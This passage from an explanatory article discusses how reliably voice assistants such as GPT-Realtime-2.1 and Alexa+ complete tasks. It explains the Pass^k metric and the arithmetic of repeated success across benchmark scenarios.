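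Scores varied almost as much by subject as by system. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 20% of its attempts in banking and 67% in travel. But the travel score doesn't measure how well it would book a trip, because the right response was usually to correct the caller or refuse. A single success rate for Alexa+ would probably hide similar differences between tasks such as managing calendars and ordering takeaway meals.

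The assistants in Tencent's November test, described earlier, scored higher when users didn't change their requests. But the tasks were different, so the higher scores don't show that voice agents improved that much between August and November.

### Succeeding every time

Someone who wants to rely on Alexa+ every week, rather than book a table once, needs to know more than the success rate on a single attempt. Researchers measure repeated success with Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. The calculation resembles the earlier one for chains of steps, but here the whole task is repeated.

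If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A couple who used it to book dinner once a week would therefore be more likely than not to have at least one failure within eight weeks. To have a 90% chance of eight straight successes, the agent would need to succeed 98.7% of the time. At the 50% success rate Pogue found for his mixture of tasks, the chance of eight straight successes would be 0.4%.

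Researchers estimate Pass^3 from five attempts by finding the share of all possible groups of three in which every attempt succeeded. Five attempts make ten such groups. If an assistant passed four of the five attempts, four of the ten groups contain only successes, so its score for that scenario is 40%. The researchers then average the scores of all the scenarios.

In *DUPLEXWORLD*, GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed all three attempts in 21% of scenarios and at least one of three in 66%. If every attempt had an independent 43.3% chance of passing, those figures would be 8% and 82%. The actual figures differ from these because the scenarios vary in difficulty. The model passes some almost every time and others almost never, so trying again often doesn't help.

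This should make Alexa+ more predictable for a particular household than its average success rate suggests. If it has booked the same restaurant correctly five times, the sixth booking is probably more likely to succeed than a first attempt at something new. Nobody seems to have published results from repeating the same booking with Alexa+, but Pogue got consistent results on other tasks. His calendar commands worked flawlessly, and his podcast failed on all four tries.
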